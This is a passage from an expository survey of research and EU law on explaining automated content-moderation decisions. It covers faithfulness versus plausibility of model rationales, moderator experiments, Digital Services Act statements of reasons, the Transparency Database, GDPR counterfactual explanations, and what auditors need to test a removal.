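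The expert comparison used two lawyers. Expert A read the facts of ten cases, knowing which article the Court had found to be violated in each, and marked the passages that supported that finding. Expert B then saw only the passages extracted by Expert A or either method, and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were enough to establish one.

Expert B rejected most of the machine passages, largely because they were unreadable. They included fragments such as "stated that, based" and dates without an event. Expert A had marked whole paragraphs that told the story in order. Expert A's passages were shorter in total than MaRC's (3,959 tokens against 5,183), so the difference wasn't just a matter of quantity.

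Namazov and colleagues conclude that the models' reasons differ substantially from those of legal experts, but their study supports only the narrower conclusion that these extracts can't serve as legal reasons. If a method highlights two words from a sentence about a six-year delay in a trial, Expert B sees only those two words and has to reject them, although the model may have relied on the delay. Showing an expert the full sentence around each fragment would help to tell whether the model's grounds were bad or the excerpt was just too short. The sample is small, with ten cases and one judge, because the expert work cost thousands of euros.

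To save that cost, the researchers had three language models do Expert B's job. The highest agreement with her was a Cohen's kappa of 0.40 (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.71), on whether passages were sufficient. This estimate is too uncertain to justify replacing her.

### Highlights that models choose themselves

A language model can also highlight the words behind its own answer if asked. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, asked four open models to do this for film reviews and news articles about forced labour. At first the models selected about 80% of the words in a review, while people had marked about 30%, so the researchers limited the models to the number of words people had chosen.

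On English film reviews, three of the models agreed moderately with people, with kappas between 0.53 and 0.60. The fourth, Mixtral, reached only 0.32 to 0.35. On the articles, agreement ranged from 0.06 to 0.44, depending on the model and the sign of forced labour it had to detect. The models had probably seen the film reviews in training, which may partly explain why agreement was higher on them. An attribution method that traces the output back through the model's layers had almost no agreement with people on either task.

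Brandl and Eberle then masked the highlighted words and measured how far the model's probability for its answer fell. The human highlights did about as well on this test as the models' own highlights and the computed ones, even though the people who made them knew nothing about the models. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, under which a report must beat an outsider's guess, the models' highlights are not evidence that the models had special knowledge of their own decisions, because a general sense of which words make a review positive would be enough to produce them.

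The researchers tested fairly small models from 2023 and 2024, and asked for highlights only when the answer was right. Their results therefore provide little evidence about what a model highlights when it is wrong, which is when the Norland post's author would want to see the highlights.

### When annotators disagree

People often disagree about which words to mark. Muscato and colleagues report an average overlap between annotators of 0.35 in one of their two hate speech datasets, evidently HateXplain, and 0.67 in the Portuguese one. On HateXplain, two annotators' highlights typically overlap about as much as "rats" overlaps with the reference for the Norland post. An explanation that misses the 0.5 threshold may therefore match the reference as well as a person's highlights would.

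A majority vote hides this. The alternative is soft labels, which record the share of annotators who chose each label, and soft rationales, which record how strongly the annotators as a group favoured each word. In the Norland case, "mayor" would keep a small weight instead of disappearing. Muscato and colleagues trained classifiers on both versions and scored them both ways, and the classifiers' ranking changed. The table shows three of their classifiers on HateXplain.

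| How the classifier used the highlights | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels | AUPRC | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Soft sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned to predict majority highlights, then to classify | 0.704 | 0.688 | 0.745 | 0.067 | 0.145 |
| Matched attention to majority highlights | 0.696 | 0.644 | 0.753 | −0.013 | 0.283 |
| Matched attention to soft highlights | 0.684 | 0.694 | 0.798 | −0.033 | 0.334 |

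The third classifier is the least accurate of the three by majority labels but the most accurate by soft labels. Its explanations match human rationales best on AUPRC. They have the best ordinary sufficiency but the worst soft sufficiency, and the ranking of all three classifiers reverses between those two measures.

Some of these differences are small, and the researchers trained with a single random seed, so another run might order the classifiers differently. Across about ten configurations, the hard and soft versions of the scores did not differ significantly on HateXplain. Two of the plausibility measures, IoU F1 and AUPRC, had a correlation of 0.01, so they are far from interchangeable.

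A classifier trained on soft labels does not always reproduce the annotators' views. In one of the paper's examples, two annotators called a post hateful and one called it offensive. The classifier highlighted words from all three annotators' rationales, which Muscato and colleagues present as a sign that it captures the annotators' diversity. But it gave a probability of 0.7 to offensive and 0.3 to hateful, nearly the reverse of the annotators' split.

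Some disagreement may also come from labelling mistakes. Eilertsen and colleagues had two specialists review 597 test posts on which their model contradicted the HateXplain label, and the specialists considered 335 of the labels doubtful. Removing the posts with doubtful labels raised the model's accuracy from 0.696 to 0.814, but an increase was inevitable because the specialists had reviewed only posts counted as the model's errors.

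### Is plausibility worth aiming for?

A platform that aims for plausibility may hide its model's errors. Suppose it trains the model to highlight "people", "Norland" and "rats" in the Norland post. The explanation then matches the human reference exactly, and a reviewer who glances at it will probably think the removal was justified. Nothing in the explanation suggests that the model ignored the attribution to the mayor.

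An explanation can even get a low plausibility score because it exposes a fault in the model. If the model rates posts about mayors too harshly, a faithful rationale might be "rats" and "mayor". That rationale has the lowest overlap of the four in the earlier table, though it is the one an engineer would most want to see. A developer who chose between explanation methods by plausibility score would tend to reject a method that produced it.

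Some researchers think the conflict between faithfulness and plausibility is exaggerated. In *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, Lu and Ma (2024) suggest designing methods that achieve both. They compared explanations with the word choices of an expert, mostly GPT-4, which they had checked against one human researcher. Shapley values and LIME scored well on fidelity and also picked many of the same top words as the expert. On two of the three datasets, both methods shared over 60% of their top four words with GPT-4, but the texts in those datasets averaged only seven to nine words, so two random choices of four words would overlap by about half.

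A better defence of human highlights is that they help find spurious cues, features that occur with a label in the training data but are unrelated to its meaning. Ribeiro and colleagues could spot their newsgroup classifier's reliance on "Posting" by reading a list of words, but nobody can read such lists for a million posts. With human highlights as a reference, software can search for posts where the model depends on words that people never mark, and an engineer can examine those posts.

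This use requires an explanation that reflects how the model decides and has not learned to imitate people. If the platform has trained the explanation on human highlights, the mismatch no longer shows, even though the model may still be using the cue. The platform therefore can't safely use the same highlights both to train an explanation and to test it.

Training on highlights might also improve the model itself, even if its explanations stay imperfect. When Mathew and colleagues trained BERT on them, accuracy rose only from 0.690 to 0.698, but a measure of how well the model separates toxic from normal posts that mention a particular group rose from 0.762 to 0.807. This is some evidence that the model relied less on whether a post mentioned a group.

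Eilertsen and colleagues' results are less encouraging. On the same measure, their model scored 0.717 without the highlights and 0.716 with them at the strongest setting. On a related measure, which is low when a model misses toxic posts about particular groups, they report a gain from 0.757, for the BERT that Mathew and colleagues trained without highlights, to 0.835 for their own model. But their model scored 0.817 without highlights, so most of that gain must have come from something other than the highlights.

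### What a match with experts establishes

A match alone shows that an explanation names words people would give as reasons for the label. It is evidence about the model only when combined with tests of the model's behaviour. If people mark "rats" and deleting "rats" sharply lowers the score, the model depends in this post on a word that people consider relevant. This makes it less likely that the model reacted to, for example, a spelling mistake or the length of the post.

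A match doesn't show that the model understood the words as people do. In an example from Mathew and colleagues, BERT relied on several of the words that annotators had marked in an antisemitic post, but labelled the post offensive where the annotators had called it hateful. A match also doesn't show that the decision was right, because annotators asked to justify a removal would probably mark the same words in the mayor's own post as in the post that condemns him.

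The reference would be more useful for moderation if annotators were also instructed to mark the words that count against removal, in this case "The mayor said" and "He should resign." An explanation that gave those words no weight would then score badly, and an engineer could see from the mismatch which part of the post the model may have ignored.

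## What explanations do for moderators, users and regulators

A moderator who reviews the Norland removal has the post and the rules, and perhaps twenty seconds to review them. The post's author has a notice and the published rules. A regulator can demand the platform's records and may get access to the model. A regulator could therefore test some parts of an explanation that the moderator and the post's author have to take on trust.

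### Moderators

Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, ran what they believe was the first experiment on whether explanations make professional moderators faster. Twenty-five Snapchat moderators, none of them new hires, each judged 2,400 English posts. They saw 800 posts without an explanation, 800 with the rule the post supposedly broke (which the researchers call a generic explanation), and 800 with a structured explanation, which tags the relevant parts of the post. For example, in "immigrants are parasites", the tags would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanizing comparison.

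The generic explanations made no measurable difference to the moderators' speed. The structured ones saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the usual time, which is about 18 minutes over 800 posts. In a survey afterwards, 84% of the moderators preferred the structured explanations. Most said they had looked at the generic ones only when in doubt, and 12% said they had ignored them.

Nine moderators became significantly faster with structured explanations, thirteen did not change and three became slower. The three who became slower had all started the experiment with the tagged posts, so they may still have been getting used to unfamiliar material.

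Neither kind of explanation significantly changed the moderators' accuracy, even on posts where the researchers had deliberately attached a wrong one. This suggests that experienced moderators don't simply accept the explanations they are shown. But the researchers measured accuracy against labels from crowdworkers, who may know less about hate speech policy than the moderators do.

The explanations in this study came from a human-annotated dataset, and the researchers corrected some by hand. About 80% of the posts had a correct explanation. The best available model for producing such explanations had an F1 score of only 53%, so a platform that used it would have shown its moderators many more errors. The study therefore measures the value of good explanations, which models could not yet reliably supply.

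The tags were justifications because they marked the words that mattered under the policy and did not describe how a model had reached its decision. For the Norland post, tags on "people from Norland" and "are rats" would help a moderator see quickly why rule 2 might apply but would not direct her to rule 5.

*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) describes a different benefit, which Google found in a pilot with its own human raters. A language model gave a verdict on each item and keywords to explain it, and the raters saw those keywords highlighted in the text. Over two weeks and more than 500 items, the share of violations the raters caught rose by 9 percentage points, and the share of flagged items that were actual violations rose by 11. The time they took did not change significantly.

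The pilot compared the raters' work with their own work from the previous two weeks, and it included only raters who had opted in. A change in the mix of content, or extra care during the trial, could explain some of the improvement. The pilot also did not test whether the model's verdicts depended on the keywords, so the raters may have benefited from a good interpretation of the post that revealed little about the model.

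### When the suggestion is wrong

In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested how the format of an explanation affects people who receive bad advice. Their 450 participants were members of the public in Germany, not moderators. Each went through a simulated social media feed, reported illegal posts and chose which provision of German criminal law applied. One group had no help, another saw a single provision highlighted with a short rationale from an AI assistant, and a third saw arguments for and against several provisions.

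| Result | Single suggestion with rationale | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Right provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Right provision when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

People who saw arguments on both sides were less likely to follow the AI's errors, but they took about half a minute longer per report. When the AI was right, the difference in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance.

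The experiment changed two things at once, though. The single suggestion came already highlighted on the form, so some participants may have followed the highlight and paid little attention to the rationale. Neither format helped people write better reasons for their reports, which two trained annotators rated about the same in all three groups.

A platform could adapt the better format for reviewing removals. For the Norland post, the screen would show rule 2 as the argument for removal and rule 5 as the argument against it, with "The mayor said" and "He should resign" as evidence. The moderator could check both arguments by reading the post and the policy, and the exception would be hard to overlook. It is unclear whether this would help professionals, who already know the rules.

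### Can readers spot an unfaithful explanation?

People can notice when an explanation contradicts itself. In a controlled experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, including the wrong ones. Inconsistencies within the explanations could reduce reliance on wrong answers. But a coherent explanation can still be wrong about the cause of a decision.

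In a master's thesis at LUT University in Finland, *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, Aziz (2026) had eight people rate explanations of 100 hate speech classifications by BERT. They saw each classification in four forms: the label alone, an explanation GPT wrote independently, one GPT wrote after seeing BERT's label, and one GPT wrote with the help of SHAP values for the words.

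Participants rated all three kinds of GPT explanation higher than the bare label for plausibility, faithfulness and trustworthiness. They trusted wrong classifications almost as much as correct ones, giving them average ratings 96% to 98% as high. Adding SHAP values raised faithfulness ratings by about 0.17 points on a five-point scale but did not make those ratings more accurate.

In Aziz's thesis, participants' ratings of explanations had almost no correlation with how well the explanations matched the words that HateXplain's annotators had highlighted. This means participants could not tell which explanations agreed with other people's highlights. Aziz treats the match as a measure of faithfulness and concludes that participants could not tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, but it is a test of plausibility.

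The participants would probably have failed a proper test too, since nobody can judge faithfulness by inspection. Eight people are too few to say much about moderators or users in general, however many ratings each gave. A well-written explanation did not help these readers notice that the classifier had made a mistake. This result about trust is the most useful one because it doesn't depend on how Aziz measured faithfulness.

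### What a platform must tell the user

In the EU, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to send a statement of reasons to a user whose content or account it restricts. The table lists what the statement must include, with invented entries for the Norland post.

| Item | Entry for the Norland post | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The restriction and, where relevant, its territory and duration | Removed throughout the EU, permanently | Outcome |
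| (b) The facts and circumstances relied on | The post compares people from Norland to rats | Fact |
| (c) Any use of automated means | Software detected and removed the post | Disclosure of automation |
| (d) For illegal content, the legal ground and why the content falls under it | Does not apply | Citation with a reason |
| (e) For a breach of the platform's terms, the contractual ground and why the content falls under it | Rule 2, because the post compares people to animals based on nationality | Citation with a reason |
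| (f) How to seek redress | An internal complaint, an out-of-court body or a court | Route of challenge |

The list does not require a fidelity score or the words that most influenced a model. Under item (c), the author learns that software was involved, but she may learn nothing about how it worked.

Item (b) comes closest to requiring a cause, because it covers the facts the platform relied on. The invented entry describes the post accurately, but if the model reacted to the word "rats" wherever it appeared, the platform did not rely on the comparison with people from Norland. The post's author can't tell this from the notice, and the platform's staff might not know it either unless they had tested the model.

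Item (e) is the most useful to the author because she can learn from it which rule to answer in an appeal. If the notice read only "your post broke our rules", she would have to guess which rule it meant.

### What platforms report

Online platforms must also send their statements, without personal data, to a public Transparency Database that the European Commission opened in September 2023. The database doesn't include the restricted posts, so researchers can't use it to judge whether the decisions were right, but they can check how specific and consistent the statements are.

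*LLMs to the Rescue* (Aspromonte, Ferraris and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the early studies. Kaushal and colleagues analysed 131 million statements from November 2023. Platforms based 99.8% of the decisions on their own terms and 0.2% on illegality. Of the statements about breaches of terms, 99.9% had no link to the terms in question, and the facts were generally too vague to show users which part of their content had caused the problem. Drolsbach and Pröllochs examined 156 million statements from two months and found that platforms had filed 49% under "Scope of Platform Service", a category so broad that it gives little indication of what was wrong.

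Some statements conflict with what the same companies publish elsewhere. According to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025), Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but recorded no fully automated decisions in the database. This matters for item (c) because an outsider who relied on the database would have concluded that a person took part in every decision.

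Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, examined 1.58 billion statements that the eight largest social media platforms in the EU submitted for March to October 2024. They found no meaningful sign that platforms had changed their moderation around the European Parliament elections that June. They can't tell whether the platforms kept their moderation the same or made changes that the database doesn't show. They also found that the early concerns about transparency persisted a year after the database opened.

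A new version of the form took effect in July 2025. It has 35 fields, including one for why the content falls under the stated ground. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) examined 25 real statements from 25 platforms to see how platforms fill in the form. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. Most of these only restated the rule or its category, described the moderation process or named no rule.

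On a stricter reading, which does not count an entry such as "Photo Quality Issue" as a reason, 24 of the 25 statements lacked such an explanation. The exception concerned a browser extension that the platform had removed for requesting two permissions it did not use, and the statement named both permissions. A developer given that explanation would know what to fix or dispute.

In other entries, platforms filled in required fields without giving useful information. One entered "VIDE", French for "empty", as the facts it relied on. Another admitted that it did not know the date of the content and had copied the date of the decision so that the form would upload.

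The sample was small, and 23 of the statements came from a single day. A language model coded the statements and Brandes checked the coding. The statements platforms send to users may also be better than the public versions. For example, they have to include redress information, which the database has no field for.

Platforms may use the catch-all category heavily partly because the form is badly designed, so those that file vague entries are not necessarily being evasive. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) compares the database's categories with the rules in platforms' terms and finds that the two seem to cover partly different subjects. Some categories also overlap, so a platform may have several plausible choices for one rule. A better form would help, but it could not make a platform explain why a particular post broke the rule it chose.

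### Expanding a vague notice

Aspromonte and colleagues propose using language models to make the statements more informative. Their software searches the platform's terms and guidelines for passages that match a statement. One model removes whatever seems irrelevant, and another writes an explanation that states the restriction, the main ground and examples of what the rule covers. They built it with 7,000 statements from Booking.com, LinkedIn and Reddit.

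Three specialists rated one output for each category of statement on each platform. The explanations' average scores for relevance, accuracy, coherence and readability ranged from 3.8 to 5.0 out of 5. Accuracy meant keeping the relevant information from the terms. No affected users took part, and nobody could compare the explanations with the posts, which the database doesn't contain.

In one example, the software explains that Reddit removed something under its rule against sharing intimate images without consent, then lists what the rule covers, including covert photographs, leaked private pictures and faked images. A user who had never read the rule would learn a lot from this, but she still wouldn't know which of these things Reddit thought she had posted.

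Aspromonte and colleagues acknowledge that the software can't explain why a platform considered a particular item a problem. If it were given the Norland post, it could state that the post compares people to rats, and might also identify that rule 5 applies. But this would be a new interpretation of the post, like that of the appeal reviewer who never saw how the first decision was made. To report the cause of the decision, the software would need evidence from the original system, such as the results of a rule removal test.

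Such software can make a notice more convincing without making it more informative about the decision, so a platform that uses it should label the text as an explanation of the rule. The software can support "Rule 2 covers comparisons such as these" from the policy, but it has no evidence for "We removed your post because it made such a comparison", which is a claim about the decision.

### Reasons from the people affected

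A user may also fail to understand a removal because she doesn't see why anyone would find her words hurtful, and quoting the policy might not help. *Mod-Guide* (Das, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tries to fill this gap with explanations from two minorities in Bangladesh, Hindus and the Indigenous Chakma people. Twenty-two members of these communities contributed 132 examples of speech they considered insensitive and explained what was wrong with each.

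The researchers gave these explanations to GPT-4 through a retrieval system and compared its feedback with and without them. In one example, a user told people demanding the army's withdrawal from the hills, where most Chakma people live, that they didn't know how little they knew. GPT-4 flagged nothing hurtful or insensitive in this remark without the community's explanations, but with them it flagged that the remark could seem dismissive or condescending and suggested a more respectful wording.

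Two experts, one from each community, reviewed the feedback on ten posts. They found the version with community explanations more informative in several cases. In another case, both versions flagged a demeaning term for Indigenous people but missed a vulgar insult aimed at Indigenous women. The test was also fairly easy for the retrieval system, because the test posts came from the same collection as the community explanations, so the system could probably retrieve the community's explanation of the post being reviewed.

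Das and colleagues then asked 15 people from majority and minority groups which of five feedback styles they found most useful. Depending on the style, GPT-4 acted as a teacher, a mediator, a judge, a representative of the country's values or a protector of minorities. Preferences differed between the ethnic majority and Indigenous participants (p = 0.0104), but did not differ significantly by religion (p = 0.596).

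The paper presents this as evidence that different ethnic groups perceive the community-based feedback differently. But participants chose between styles, not between feedback with and without the community's explanations, so the result doesn't show that the explanations changed anyone's rating. With only 15 participants, even the finding about styles is tentative.

Such feedback explains why a community objects to a remark, which is a reason to have a rule or to write more carefully, but not what made a moderation system remove a post. People from Norland could tell the author why the comparison with rats is hurtful, and she would agree, since that is why she wants the mayor to resign.

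### Regulators and courts

Two other EU laws give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, though neither fits the Norland removal well. Article 86 of the AI Act applies to certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems. The affected person can ask the organization that used the system to explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring and credit scoring but not ordinary content moderation.

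Article 86 of the Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so its date may not have moved. It may still have little practical effect until those duties apply, because it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems.

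The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of some automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract because a credit agency, using an automated assessment, had found that she was not creditworthy. She wanted to know how the agency had reached that result.

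The Court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. A plausible account would not be enough, as with the principal reasons in a US adverse action notice. The agency also could not just give her a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation, because she could not understand the decision from that. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

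This suggestion is a counterfactual, and it brings EU law much closer to the causal questions that engineers can test. If a company claims that a higher income would have led to approval, someone with access to the system can change the income and see whether the decision changes. If the company objects that the details are trade secrets, it must give them to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see.

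A true counterfactual can still be unhelpful. The platform could truthfully tell the Norland author that her post would have stayed up without the word "Norland". She would learn how to get a post past the filter, but not whether rule 5 had affected the model's decision. The platform chooses which of many true counterfactuals to report, and it may not choose the one that would help her most.

This right might not apply to her, because it covers only fully automated decisions that use personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects. Losing one post probably doesn't qualify, although losing an account that someone depends on for income might.

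### What an auditor would need

Unlike the author, an auditor can run the system again, but only if the platform has kept the right records. The table lists four reasons the platform might give for the Norland removal and what the auditor would need to test each one.

| Stated reason | Records needed | Test |
|---|---|---|
| "The post breaks rule 2" | The full post, the public policy as it stood that day and any internal guidance | Read the rules together, including exceptions |
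| "The model applied rule 2" | The exact prompt, any retrieved passages, the model version and its settings | Rerun without rule 2, and separately without an unrelated rule |
| "The comparison with rats led to the removal" | The same records, the score and the removal threshold | Edit the post and compare both the scores and the outcomes |
| "A moderator confirmed the decision" | What she saw, in what order, how long she took and what she decided | Compare her decisions on similar posts with and without the model's verdict on screen |

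The platform must keep a working copy of the model, since a newer version might respond differently. If the model's answers vary from run to run, the auditor also needs to run the original input several times before changing it, or she might mistake ordinary variation for the effect of a rule.

The statement of reasons can't replace these records. Brandes argues that a good decision record should let a reader explain the decision, see what it does and doesn't establish, work through it again and challenge it. The record must also be true, and software that reads only the record can't verify that. Brandes took a complete record of a decision about a dataset label and changed a dissenting vote to agreement. The falsified record passed all four of his automated checks.

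He also wrote a truthful record of a wrong decision, in which a system had applied a rule to a case the rule didn't cover. That record passed the checks too, but a person could find the error by applying the stated rule to the listed facts. A truthful record of the Norland removal would also let a person do this if it included rule 5 and the full post.

To detect a false record, the auditor needs a second source that was not written by whoever made the decision. Suppose the platform recorded that the model considered rule 5 and found it didn't apply. An automatic log of the prompt might show that the model never received rule 5. This precaution is reasonable, because in a survey cited by Brandes, some of the 100 practitioners described colleagues who adjusted or falsified records.

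When US courts review a government agency's decision, they consider the grounds the agency gave when it acted and distrust new reasons it offers later. This makes it harder for a human institution to invent a justification after someone complains. The same approach offers much less protection with a language model, which can produce a verdict and attach a fitting rule within the same second. A timestamp would prove that the citation of rule 2 existed when the platform removed the post, but not that the rule affected the decision.
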